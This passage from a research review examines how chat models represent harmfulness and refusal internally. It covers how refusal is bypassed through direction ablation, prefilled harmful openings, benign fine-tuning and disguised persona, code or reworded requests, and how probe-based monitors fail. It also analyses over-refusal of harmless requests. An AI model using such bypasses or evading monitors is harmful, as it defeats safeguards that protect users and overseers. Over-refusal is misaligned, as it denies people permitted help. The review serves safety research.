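Adding the harmfulness direction made the model call a cake recipe harmful. Adding the refusal direction left its answer about the cake unchanged, but an intervention with no effect would give the same result, so this is weak evidence by itself. The bomb request is stronger evidence. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made the model even more likely to answer "Certainly" when asked whether a bomb could cause harm, but the answer switched to "No". The steering seems more likely to have favoured a word that sounds like a refusal than to have made the model judge a bomb harmless.

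A reader of the researchers' online summary objected to how they scored this test. They measured "refusal rate" as the share of "No" answers, whereas in their other steering experiments it meant the share of replies with stock phrases such as "Sorry". Since a model that says "No" has still answered the question, the reader argued that the refusal direction had failed to cause a real refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

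The researchers confirmed that they had counted "No" answers. They replied that the term "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does, and that the direction seems mostly to encode the words the model learned to refuse with during fine-tuning. They left open whether models also represent the more abstract idea of declining to answer.

The objection doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, which changed the model's answer about harm, but it does make the refusal direction harder to interpret. "Refusal words" can't mean specific English phrases, because directions found with English prompts also control refusal in other languages, and Llama 3 8B could still write a refusal sentence after Arditi and colleagues removed the direction. All these results would fit a direction that pushes the model towards negative replies in general.

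*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), a study of models that reason in writing before they answer, reports a similar test in which a model did decline. Asked to classify requests, the model answered "I cannot assist" when steered against a "compliance" direction and "it is safe" when steered against a "perceived harmfulness" direction. The compliance direction isn't identical to Zhao and colleagues' refusal direction, but the result suggests that the split between judging harm and deciding to refuse doesn't depend on treating "No" as a refusal.

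The split also offers another explanation for Gemma's claim that yoga is dangerous. In safety training data, a refusal usually comes before a rationale about harm. A model steered to begin with "I cannot" may then give such a rationale even if its harmfulness signal is low. Arditi and colleagues did not measure a separate harmfulness signal, so this is only a possibility.

### How similar the two directions are in each layer

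Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 is only about 0.1. But the similarity depends on the layer, so a single figure can mislead. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured it throughout Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts and the same two token positions. The directions are most similar around layer 12 of 32, diverge in layers 20 to 28, and are almost at right angles at layer 27.

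Adding either the harmfulness or the refusal direction at layer 12 also adds a good deal of the other. For example, raising the harmfulness signal by 5 would raise the refusal signal by 4 if the cosine similarity were 0.8, but by only 0.25 if it were 0.05. A test meant to separate the two signals has to use layers where their directions have low similarity.

Some of the divergence in late layers may come from the choice of token positions. At the last instruction token, the model predicts the first header token, which is always the same, while at the last header token it predicts the first word of its reply. Activations in late layers increasingly reflect the next token, so directions from these two positions would probably diverge near the output even if the model had only one signal. Layer 27 is also too close to the output to have qualified in Arditi and colleagues' search. Low similarity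 in late layers is therefore weaker evidence for two signals than the reply inversion test.

Chua and colleagues also measured both signals at layer 27 for three kinds of disguised harmful request that had drawn harmful answers. Requests framed around a persona kept a strong harmfulness signal but had a low refusal signal. Requests hidden in code had low readings on both. Reworded requests had a low harmfulness signal but a raised refusal signal, even though the model complied. This last result doesn't fit the researchers' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. It suggests that a raised refusal signal this late in the model isn't enough to cause a refusal. The researchers then measured both signals in the model's replies and trained models so that the two rise together.

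### How one signal affects the other

The two signals must be connected, since adding the harmfulness direction causes refusals. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* examines which information passes between them. Chat models can judge whether many kinds of behaviour are right or wrong, and refusal could in principle depend on all of that moral information. The paper tested this on OLMo, an open model, by swapping a growing number of dimensions of this information between prompts. The model's moral judgements shifted more as the number grew, but the effect on refusal levelled off after one dimension, the one for harm. This suggests that the model could judge a request wrong in other ways without becoming more likely to refuse it.

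The connection is also asymmetric. Maruyama and Pace steered Olmo 3 7B, a newer model in the same series, along harmfulness directions and tested it on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of them. Adding the directions raised refusals to nearly 100% in some cases, but subtracting them lowered refusals only modestly. They infer that harmfulness is only one input to refusal. This fits the earlier evidence that many kinds of judgement can raise a shared refusal component, because other judgements could sustain refusals after the harmfulness signal has fallen.

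### Fine-tuning that weakens refusal

If the signals are separate, training might change one without changing the other. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' behaviour reversed but the harmfulness signal barely changed.

In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea with ordinary training data, which can also weaken refusals. For example, Llama 3.1 8B normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. It began to answer after fine-tuning on 1,600 everyday instructions, but still refused after the same amount of training on school maths problems.

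The researchers made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. To see what had changed inside the models, they trained probes on the original models to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions without retraining. Reusing the probes tested whether the information about harmfulness was still where it was in the original model, while training new ones would have shown only that it survived in some form.

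They measured how many standard deviations separated the average probe scores of harmful and harmless requests, then divided that number by the same measurement for the original model. A result of 1 means the probe separates the two groups as well as it did in the original model. At the last instruction token, every version scored between 0.97 and 1.13, including a version of Ministral 8B that answered 92% of harmful requests.

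At the last header token, by contrast, the typical version with weakened refusal scored 0.38, compared with 0.87 for versions that still refused. A score of 0.38 means that groups five standard deviations apart in the original model would now be 1.9 apart. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed in place. With the original cutoff, the probe at this position typically missed 39% of harmful requests in the weakened versions, compared with at most 3% at the last instruction token.

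The separation at the header was smaller in versions whose compliance with harmful requests had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Within individual models, too, the requests that had moved furthest were the ones the model now answered.

Fine-tuning on replies might disturb everything at the last header token, because the model predicts the first word of the reply there. Cao and colleagues tested this by training another probe to tell long requests from short ones. Its separation at that token fell to 0.72 in versions that still refused and to 0.58 in versions with weakened refusal, so some of the change is general. But the harmfulness probe lost less separation than the length probe in the versions that still refused and much more in those with weakened refusal, so general disturbance can't explain the whole pattern.

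These are only correlations, but they are consistent with ordinary fine-tuning leaving the harm judgement unchanged and weakening the step that turns it into a refusal.

### Latent Guard

If the harmfulness signal remains when a model fails to refuse, a developer could use it as a filter. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard, which takes a request's activation at the last instruction token and classifies the request by the nearest cluster. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a newer version of Meta's harmful-content classifier.

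The largest reported gap between Latent Guard and Llama Guard 3 was on harmful requests that had been reworded to sound persuasive and that the chat model had not refused. With Qwen 2, Latent Guard classified 75% of them correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. On the other tests, the researchers describe Latent Guard as competitive with Llama Guard 3 and sometimes better.

Every persuasive request in that test was harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The scores on harmless requests therefore matter just as much, and Latent Guard did well there too, correctly classifying as harmless many requests that the chat model had wrongly refused. The harmfulness signal itself seems to have failed on the remaining 25% of persuasive requests, so not every harmful answer comes from a model that detected the harm and answered anyway.

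### Harm or wording?

Harmful test prompts differ from harmless ones in wording as well as harm. They use words like "bomb" and "hack", and often follow set patterns such as "Write a tutorial on". A direction that separates the two groups might represent only these differences in wording.

Maruyama and Pace show how easily a direction can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones without reflecting a judgment of harm. They followed Olmo 3 7B through 39 stages of training and computed directions for seven kinds of harm at each stage. They scored each direction by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On new prompts from the same data sets, the scores were already very high at the start, when the model's parameters were still random. A model with random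 parameters can't judge harm, but it does turn different words into different activations, so the direction could separate the prompts by vocabulary.

Rewording the test prompts lowered some of the early scores from around 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The untrained model's score fell to near chance only when the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones. Maruyama and Pace conclude that a high score on prompts like those used to find a direction is at best a generous first indication. The trained chat model still scored well on the reworded prompts, so it had apparently learned more than vocabulary.

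The matched prompts came from Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on models with up to 72 billion parameters and tested them on unfamiliar data. One probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 99.4% on prompts like its training data but detected only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in another collection. They also replaced the dangerous part of harmful prompts with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these edited prompts as harmful. Most of the errors disappeared when the researchers rephrased the edited prompts.

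These findings especially weaken the evidence from fine-tuning. If a probe can succeed on an untrained model by detecting vocabulary, it should also succeed after fine-tuning, whether or not the model can still judge harm. Cao and colleagues address part of this concern by reporting that their results hold for requests of matched length and for requests from unfamiliar sources, though the probe was weaker on the unfamiliar ones even before fine-tuning.

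The exceptions in Zhao and colleagues' study are harder to explain by wording alone. Harmless requests that a model refuses often contain alarming words, as in "How to kill a Python process", yet they clustered with other harmless requests at the last instruction token. The probes that Wang, Wei and colleagues trained wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of such prompts as harmful. The two studies may differ because they used different layers and classification methods, but the difference also shows that the result depends on how researchers measure harmfulness.

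The reply inversion test is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction involves more than wording. Adding a direction that represented only vocabulary should not make a model answer that baking a cake could cause harm. The models can also identify unsafe prompts when asked directly. Wang, Wei and colleagues asked three of them whether prompts were safe, and they classified 96.5% to 100% correctly. The harmfulness direction most likely mixes a real harm judgement with features of topic and phrasing. If so, its effect on the model's answers is good evidence of a harm judgement, but a high reading on one request is much weaker evidence.

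Topic may also explain why Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. In Olmo 3 7B, the direction for privacy violations remained very different from the general harm direction throughout training, while the direction for violence remained close to it. A single harmfulness direction is an average over several judgements and may miss some kinds of harm.

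### Refusing without a harm judgement

With separate signals for harm and refusal, a model can refuse a request even when its harmfulness signal is low. This is one explanation of over-refusal. The more obvious one is that the model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) supports the view that judging harm and deciding to refuse are separate signals by comparing refusals of harmful and harmless requests. A single direction captured refusals of harmful requests across tasks. The directions for refusals of harmless requests varied with the task, such as translation or summarising, and lay within the clusters of ordinary requests for that task. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of refusal from the early layers onwards. If the model had mistaken the harmless requests for harmful ones, their activations should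 have looked more like those of harmful requests.

Training is a likely cause. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful requests from safety training data and removed the harmful parts, leaving mentions of harmless events or simple requests for help. The trained models had learned to refuse some of these leftovers, and tended to refuse other harmless requests with similar activations. So a phrase that often appears in refused requests may raise the refusal signal without the model first judging the request harmful.

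In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the parameters behind four abilities: writing harmful text, refusing, explaining why something is harmful, and detecting harm. The four sets barely overlapped, which supports the separation between judging harm and refusing with a method that doesn't use directions or token positions. When the researchers disabled parameters related to harmfulness, the models sometimes refused even when asked only to explain or detect harm. This points to refusal as a fallback that evidently doesn't require a better grasp of the danger.

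Chen (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, gives a somewhat different account. Over-refused and harmful prompts become less separate in deeper layers, which may make it harder for the model to distinguish them clearly. Training on harmful examples also tends to push over-refused prompts towards refusal. The model may become confused about harm in its late layers, or the refusal signal may dominate there after an accurate earlier judgement, as the results of Maskey and colleagues would suggest. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could ask the model whether the request is harmful while steering it, as in the reply inversion test.

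### Complying despite a harm judgement

In the opposite mismatch, a model gives a harmful answer even though its harmfulness signal is high. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that vary how much computation each token receives, found that 62 of 200 harmful prompts had a reading on the dangerous side at layer 20, partway through the model, but still led to a harmful answer. In related tests, changing which later computations the model ran could reverse a refusal after the danger was readable. The outcome therefore depends on the later layers as well as on the judgement.

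The two mismatches call for different fixes. More examples of harmful and harmless requests may help a model that confuses them, but may do little for one that already distinguishes them and fails to act on the difference. The reverse problem is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests. Removing the refusal direction would stop many of these refusals, but it would also stop refusals of harmful requests, because both depend on it.

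In the burglar example, the request could produce a noticeable harmfulness signal at its last word, "story", but almost no refusal signal at the end of the header. The model could then refuse in the fifth paragraph without making a new judgement that burglary is harmful, if something in the story strengthened the existing judgement's effect on the next word. Alternatively, a phrase in the fourth paragraph could raise the refusal signal by resembling requests the model learned to refuse, without changing the harmfulness signal.

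## What the model registers while it reads its own output

The change happens at tokens the model wrote, whichever explanation of the burglar's refusal is right. Zhao and colleagues computed their harmfulness and refusal directions from prompts, so these may not suit tokens in the middle of a reply. Chua and colleagues therefore computed a second pair of directions from replies.

### Directions from reply tokens

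They collected harmful answers to harmful prompts, refusals of harmful prompts, and ordinary answers to harmless prompts. The models normally refuse harmful prompts, so to get harmful answers the researchers removed the prompt-side refusal direction while the model was writing. For each reply they averaged the activations at one layer over the first 32 tokens, then averaged over all replies of the same kind. Write a for the average of the harmful answers, b for the refusals and c for the harmless answers. The directions are

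reply harmfulness direction = (a − c) / |a − c|

reply refusal direction = (b − a) / |b − a|

where the bars stand for a vector's length.

The refusal formula compares two kinds of reply to harmful prompts, refusals and answers, so the subject of the prompts largely cancels out. The difference between declining and answering remains, including the difference in wording between "I cannot help" and the start of a set of instructions. The harmfulness formula compares replies to different prompts, so it keeps differences in topic. For instance, one of the harmless examples recommends books on Roman history.

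The average harmful answer differs from the average harmless one by a − c, which lies exactly along the harmfulness direction. If this direction has a positive cosine similarity with the refusal direction, harmful answers must also have a higher average refusal signal. At layer 27 the similarity is 0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.69 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so a gap of 10 in the average harmfulness signal comes with a gap of 2.7 in the average refusal signal in Llama and 6.9 in Qwen, although none of these answers contained a refusal.

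In Llama's late layers, each reply direction stays close to the matching prompt direction. In Qwen, the similarities at layer 27 are only 0.31 for harmfulness and 0.30 for refusal, so a prompt direction would be a poor way to measure either one in Qwen's replies. Chua and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more model families, using models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. In each family, the matching prompt and reply directions pointed at least partly the same way.

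### Harm that the model missed in the prompt

The researchers used the new directions to re-examine disguised requests that had drawn harmful answers. In Llama, reworded requests had a lower harmfulness signal at the end of the request than harmless requests did, in nearly every layer. Once the model was answering, the signal rose to about the level of openly harmful answers. Requests framed around a persona already had a strong harmfulness signal in the prompt, and it stayed strong in the reply.

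The finding that models register harm while writing it, even after missing it in the prompt, holds clearly for reworded requests but only partly for requests hidden in code. Replies to the requests in code differed from harmless replies, but their readings were only moderate. The refusal signal in these replies was negative in Llama's late layers and stayed near zero in Qwen.

The refusal signal was also high in the replies to reworded and persona requests. Chua and colleagues conclude that it "comes too late to redirect the generation trajectory". That is plausible, but they did not test it by making the signal appear earlier or later. A simpler explanation, at least for Qwen, is that the harmfulness and refusal directions overlap, so a rise in the harmfulness signal also raises the refusal signal by most of the same amount. The plotted values also come from the token position where each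 kind of reply peaked, not from the average over 32 tokens, so the signal at a typical token would be weaker.

### Inserting a second assistant header

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) followed the signal much further into the reply in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They recorded activations every 25 tokens over the first 500 tokens of each reply in 30,000 conversations, a third of which had harmful replies. This gave 600,000 sets of activations. They used another 3,000 conversations as a test set.

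At each stop they read the activation at two tokens. The first was the last token written so far. The second was in a new assistant header, which they inserted at that point as if a fresh reply were about to begin. They used the header's word "assistant" in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and "model" in Gemma 2. Since the header never varies, any difference between harmful and harmless conversations at that token must come from earlier tokens.

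Linear probes on the inserted header classified more than 99.5% of the test readings correctly. This held across model families, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and GPT-OSS. Probes on the last written token did much worse in every layer. Two thirds of the conversations were harmless, so a probe that always predicted "harmless" would be right about 67% of the time.

The separation at the header grows as the reply gets longer. Zhang and colleagues plotted activations from Llama 3.1 8B in two dimensions using t-SNE, which places similar activations close together. Harmful and harmless conversations overlap immediately after the prompt. As the reply continues, the activations at inserted headers split into two groups, while those at the last written token become more mixed. These plots are only suggestive, since reducing thousands of numbers to two can hide a difference that a probe would find.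 The growth makes sense, however, because a header inserted after 200 tokens can draw on all of them, and by then the reply to a disguised request has usually become openly harmful.

It is less clear why the last written token does so badly when it can draw on the same text. This may be partly because the token is a different word each time, and its activation also has to represent that word and help predict the next one. This variation could hide the harm signal. But inserting only a line break, which is the same every time like the header, gave a much weaker signal than inserting any header token. The header itself therefore seems to matter, which would make sense if refusals in the training data nearly always follow it.

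An example from Gemma 2 is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues tracked seven features linked to refusal while the model read a harmful reply. The features stayed almost inactive until an inserted header, where they rose sharply, mainly at the word for the model's role and the line break after it. The example covers only one prompt, and the feature dictionary came from the version of Gemma without chat training.

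Ordinary fine-tuning barely weakened this signal. After 1,000 steps of training on everyday instructions, the header probe still flagged more than 99% of harmful replies in Gemma 2 9B, 100 tokens into the reply. Cao and colleagues found that after only 200 steps on similar data, readings at the end of the prompt lost more than half their separation in models whose refusals weakened. The results may differ because 100 tokens of harmful text give a model much more to detect than a one-line request does. Cao and colleagues also used a learning rate 20 times higher, so their training probably changed the models more.

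### Refusal rates at the same depths

Zhang and colleagues found that refusals become less common as a harmful reply gets longer, whereas they should become more common if they followed the header reading. The team placed the first part of a harmful reply in the model's turn, let the model continue, and searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases. They tested unmodified chat models, which the paper calls "base models" despite their safety training. The models refused nearly 100% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, when none of the reply was in place, and fewer than 10% when the first 25 tokens were.

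By 500 tokens, refusals had almost disappeared. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B on four sets of harmful requests, along with the share of those replies that the header probe flagged.

| Source of requests | Model refused within 50 tokens | Header probe flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 100% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 100% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 100% |

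The drop also occurs in at least one large commercial model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, refused fewer than 25% of the AdvBench requests after 100 tokens and between 0% and about 15% after more tokens. Nobody outside Anthropic can read the model's activations, so this result extends only the behavioural part of the finding.

So the evidence of harm inside the model grows while refusals become rarer, probably because training has tied refusal to the start of a reply. When the researchers let a model continue from the inserted header, it often refused, and they built a safeguard based on this behavior.

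Unlike in the burglar story, the harmful text in the experiment came from another model, a GPT that the researchers had fine-tuned to answer harmful requests. The text was also harmful from its first words, whereas a story may become objectionable only gradually. Because of the 50-token limit, a refusal starting at the sixtieth token counted as no refusal. The figures show that refusing soon after a harmful opening is rare, but they are weaker evidence of how often a long reply contains a refusal somewhere.

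### Whether ordinary reply tokens carry the signal

Chua and colleagues found clear harm readings at ordinary reply tokens, but Zhang and colleagues found those tokens so unreliable that they inserted a header instead. Much of this apparent disagreement probably comes from averaging, since Chua and colleagues built their directions from averages over 32 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues read one token at a time.

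Suppose harmful text raises the reading at each token by 0.3 standard deviations. If the readings follow bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the harmful and harmless averages misclassifies about 44% of single tokens, hardly better than guessing. Averaging over n independent tokens leaves the shift the same but divides the standard deviation by √n. With 32 tokens, the shift is therefore about 0.3 × √32 = 1.7 of the smaller standard deviations, and the error falls to about 20%.

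Readings from real tokens are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context and their readings tend to be too high or too low together. If every pair of tokens had a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the average would be √((1 + 31 × 0.1) / 32), or 0.36 of the single-token value. The shift would then be about 0.84 standard deviations instead of 1.7. A longer average would hardly help, because at that correlation the shift can't exceed 0.95 standard deviations for any number of tokens.

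Measurements on real models confirm that averaging helps. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a model's written reasoning whether its final answer would be harmful. Across seven models, probes on the last token had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.91 for probes that averaged over tokens. The last-token probe's estimated probability of harm changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that monitors replies as a model writes them and smooths its readings over consecutive tokens to reduce such fluctuations.

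How well a probe works also depends on whether the reply is finished. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested probes on replies that Qwen 2.5 32B had written itself. On complete replies, the last-token probe did almost as well as the averaging probe, with an AUROC of 0.972 against 0.982. On unfinished replies, the last-token probe caught only 62% of harmful replies, while the averaging probe caught 91%. The last-token probe also raised false alarms on 14.5% of safe replies, compared with 8.1% for the averaging probe.

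Part of that gap comes from how Guan and colleagues set the cutoffs. They based each one on the probe's highest score anywhere in each safe reply, so a probe with erratic scores needs a high cutoff and misses more harmful replies. Still, the results suggest that reading a single token works much better at the end of a complete text than in the middle. Zhang and colleagues stopped every 25 tokens, which will mostly have been in the middle of a sentence.

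A direction also works best at the kind of token position where it was fitted. When *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) applied directions fitted at the last token of a text to every token and kept the highest score, accuracy fell. The paper notes that directions fitted on all the tokens might have done better. A probe can therefore fail in the middle of a reply because it was fitted at a different position, even if the activations there contain the information.

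On this evidence, ordinary reply tokens carry a weak, erratic harm signal that becomes clear only when a researcher averages it or the model gathers it at a header. The maps from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the signal at single tokens also weakens as the reply goes on. No one seems to have checked whether it really weakens or is only harder to see. A simple test would be to average the reply tokens around each of the stopping points Zhang and colleagues used.

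### A harm signal applied once or at every step

None of this shows that the harm signal in a reply affects what the model writes next. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) tested this by steering Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model has 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18.

They computed a harmfulness direction from prompts and added it at layer 10 during a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. To follow the effect, they converted the activations at later layers into token probabilities as if each were the last layer. The table gives the change in the log probability of refusal words.

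| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from steering | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

Compared with no steering, the steering makes refusal words about 5.5 times as probable at layer 10 but only about a quarter as probable at the output. Kompella and Mahajan describe the effect as fading within about two layers, although in these figures most of the loss comes after layer 12. Adding the direction in several layers at once extended the effect by only a layer or two.

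By contrast, adding the same direction at layer 10 every time the model wrote a token made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered (95% confidence interval 50% to 78%). Adding a random direction of the same strength made it refuse about 13%. Steering along the harmfulness direction led to refusals of only 4% of harmless requests. Among the layers compared, the effect was strongest at layer 8, at 93%, and had dropped to 29% by layer 14.

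Kompella and Mahajan conclude that the model assembles its refusal as it writes instead of computing it in one pass. However, the two tests differ in more than the number of steps. In the single pass, the log-probability of refusal words at the output was about −38 before steering, so the model was very unlikely to start a refusal at that token. Even a fivefold increase would leave the probability close to zero. The repeated test counts a refusal anywhere in the final answer, after a stretch of written reasoning. A small push at each token could change a few words of that reasoning, and those words could then influence the rest. In that case, the harm signal would act partly through the text the model has written.

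Kompella and Mahajan also computed a refusal direction from the difference between refused and answered requests, measured at the point where the model gives its verdict. The direction separated the two groups well, but adding it caused a refusal in at most one of five attempts. A signal can therefore accompany refusals without reliably causing them. This is another reason for caution about the "late" refusal signal that Chua and colleagues found, because they did not test whether it could stop a reply.

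The repeated steering began with the first token the model wrote, when refusing is easiest, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the harm signal appeared only after a hundred tokens, as it might in the burglar story. The steering was also strong, at about 27% of the usual length of an activation. The results on generation come from this one reasoning model. The study used its second model, Qwen 3 30B, only to check which parts of the network write the refusal.

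### Judgement or subject matter

A reading that rises as a reply becomes harmful could reflect the model's classification of the text as harmful, or only the text's subject. A reply about explosives, for example, contains more and more words about explosives as it goes on. Either signal would grow as the reply gets longer, even if the prompt gave little indication of what the reply would contain.

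Subject matter is easy to read from a model's activations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm on two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It found high accuracy across the layers and categories it reports, but used only ten prompts per category. The general harm probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, a mistake the probes of Wang, Wei and colleagues also often made.

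The inserted header does better on this point. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words, the header probe flagged only 0.4% of Gemma 2 9B's replies. But a reply about how to "kill" a computer process soon turns to computers, so its topic is harmless too. The result therefore shows that the probe doesn't simply react to single words, but not whether it detects a judgement of harm or just a harmful topic.

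The probe might also have learned to recognise a writing style. According to the appendix of *Any-Depth Alignment*, all the harmful replies in the training data came from one GPT model that the researchers had fine-tuned, but according to the main text, they came from public collections of conversations. The same GPT model wrote the harmful replies used to measure the refusal rates above. If the appendix is right, a probe could do well on those replies by recognising that model's style. Style can't fully explain the results, because the probe also caught nearly all the harmful replies that Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 wrote themselves in answer to disguised requests.

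Wording is an even bigger problem for the refusal signal. Xu's *The Geometry of Jailbreaks* averaged activations over the first eight reply tokens in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how far apart refusals, harmful answers and harmless answers were, relative to their spread. Refusals and harmless answers were furthest apart, at 0.57. Harmful answers were about as far from harmless answers (0.25) as from refusals (0.28). Xu expects the large gap because refusals are worded so differently from ordinary answers. The two smaller figures are uncertain because the harmful group had only 47 replies.

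*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar for replies in which the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction from a probe mainly raised the probability of the words that open such replies. The direction from a difference in means also reflected the topic of the questions. Chua and colleagues used a difference in means too, but for refusal they compared two kinds of reply to harmful prompts, which should remove much of the topic's influence.

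Some evidence suggests that the harm signal isn't just a by-product of producing harmful text. Orgad and colleagues disabled the parameters that models need to write harmful replies and found that the models could still mostly detect and explain harm. The text in the prefilled replies also came from another model, so the signal measured at the header must come from reading that text. But recognising the text's subject would be enough to produce this signal.

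*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) offers a good model for a stricter test. The researchers studied detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule. In one example, the rule requires a company to delete personal data within 90 days, and the company keeps it for 400. The detector flags the case, but it still does so when the researchers delete the rule or replace it with an unrelated one. None of the fast detectors they tested, including probes, depended properly on the rule. One cited the right clause more than 90% of the time, but its verdict barely changed when the researchers swapped that clause for one permitting the conduct.

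To rule out such shortcuts, Sadhu and colleagues crossed two rules with two scenarios so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicted the right verdict. The same design would work for replies. A researcher could write one passage about opening a specific lock and another about switching off a specific alarm, then use each passage unchanged in replies to two different users.

| Passage in the reply | User owns the lock; a neighbour owns the alarm | User owns the alarm; a neighbour owns the lock |
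|---|---|---|
| Opening the lock | harmless | harmful |
| Switching off the alarm | harmful | harmless |

Each passage is harmful once and harmless once, and so is each user's situation. A direction that reflects only subject matter would give the lock passage about the same reading in both columns, so it could do no better than chance at identifying the harmful cells. If the direction reflects judgement, its reading would be higher in the harmful cells, even though the passage's tokens are identical. Researchers could compare both methods on the same text by taking readings over 32 tokens and at an inserted header.

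A difference between the cells would show only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers could remove the reply harmfulness direction from the passage, but not from the prompt or the original header, and then ask the model whether following the passage would wrong anyone. In the burglar story, they could remove the direction from the fourth paragraph and check whether the apology in the fifth disappears.

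## Why refusals start at the first word or at a sentence break

As a harmful reply gets longer, the evidence of harm in the model's activations grows, yet refusals become rarer. The timing of a refusal must therefore depend on more than the harm signal. It also depends on which tokens safety training affects. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* by comparing chat models with their base models token by token.

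### The tokens that safety training changes

Qi and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. They took 330 harmful instructions from a public test set and paired each with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. At every token of these answers, they compared the probabilities that the chat model and the base model gave for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

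D = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p(w) is the chat model's probability for token w, q(w) is the base model's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the two models assign every token the same probability.

Suppose the next token can only open a refusal or do something else. At the first position, the chat model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.10. The KL divergence is then D = 0.96 ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 ln(0.04/0.90) = 2.05. If the probabilities twenty tokens later are 0.12 and 0.10, D is only 0.002.

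For both model families, D was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the chat model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

Some of this pattern probably has nothing to do with safety. Chat training changes how a model opens any reply, whereas in the middle of a fluent answer the preceding words leave little choice, so any two good models would agree more there than at the start. A comparison with harmless answers would show how much of the pattern is due to safety training. The models' behaviour suggests that a good deal of it is. When Qi and colleagues began the reply with part of a harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to more than half as that part got longer.

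One reason for this effect is that few fine-tuning examples begin to comply and then refuse. Qi and colleagues also point to preference training, in which the model learns from scores on replies it has written itself. If it already opens with a refusal 999 times in 1,000, training can penalise what follows a harmful opening in only one reply in 1,000. Developers can add examples that refuse after starting to comply, but nothing in standard methods encourages this.

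### How an opening commits the rest of a reply

Changing the first few tokens of a reply can be enough to change whether it is harmful, because those tokens strongly affect the rest. Qi and colleagues showed this with base models, which have no refusal training. They started the reply with a refusal phrase, let the model continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether the result was harmful.

| Opening placed in the reply | Harmful replies, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma 7B base |
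|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In ordinary writing, "I apologize, but I cannot" is rarely followed by compliance, and a base model has learned that pattern from its training text. "I apologize" alone can be followed by more kinds of text, so it has a weaker effect. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making a refusal opening likely. Among the chat models, Llama 2 began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions, and Gemma began with "I am unable" on 96.7%.

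Newer models show the same concentration at the start. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,512 refusals from seven open models with roughly 2 to 27 billion parameters. Only 31 (0.36%) opened as if to comply and declined later. In those 31, the refusal began after a median of 22 tokens, and in 29 it came before the model had provided any of the requested content. In a typical example, the model offers help with creative writing and then declines to write fake reviews. However, the study capped replies at 128 tokens, so its count could not include refusals that began later, such as in the fifth paragraph of a story.

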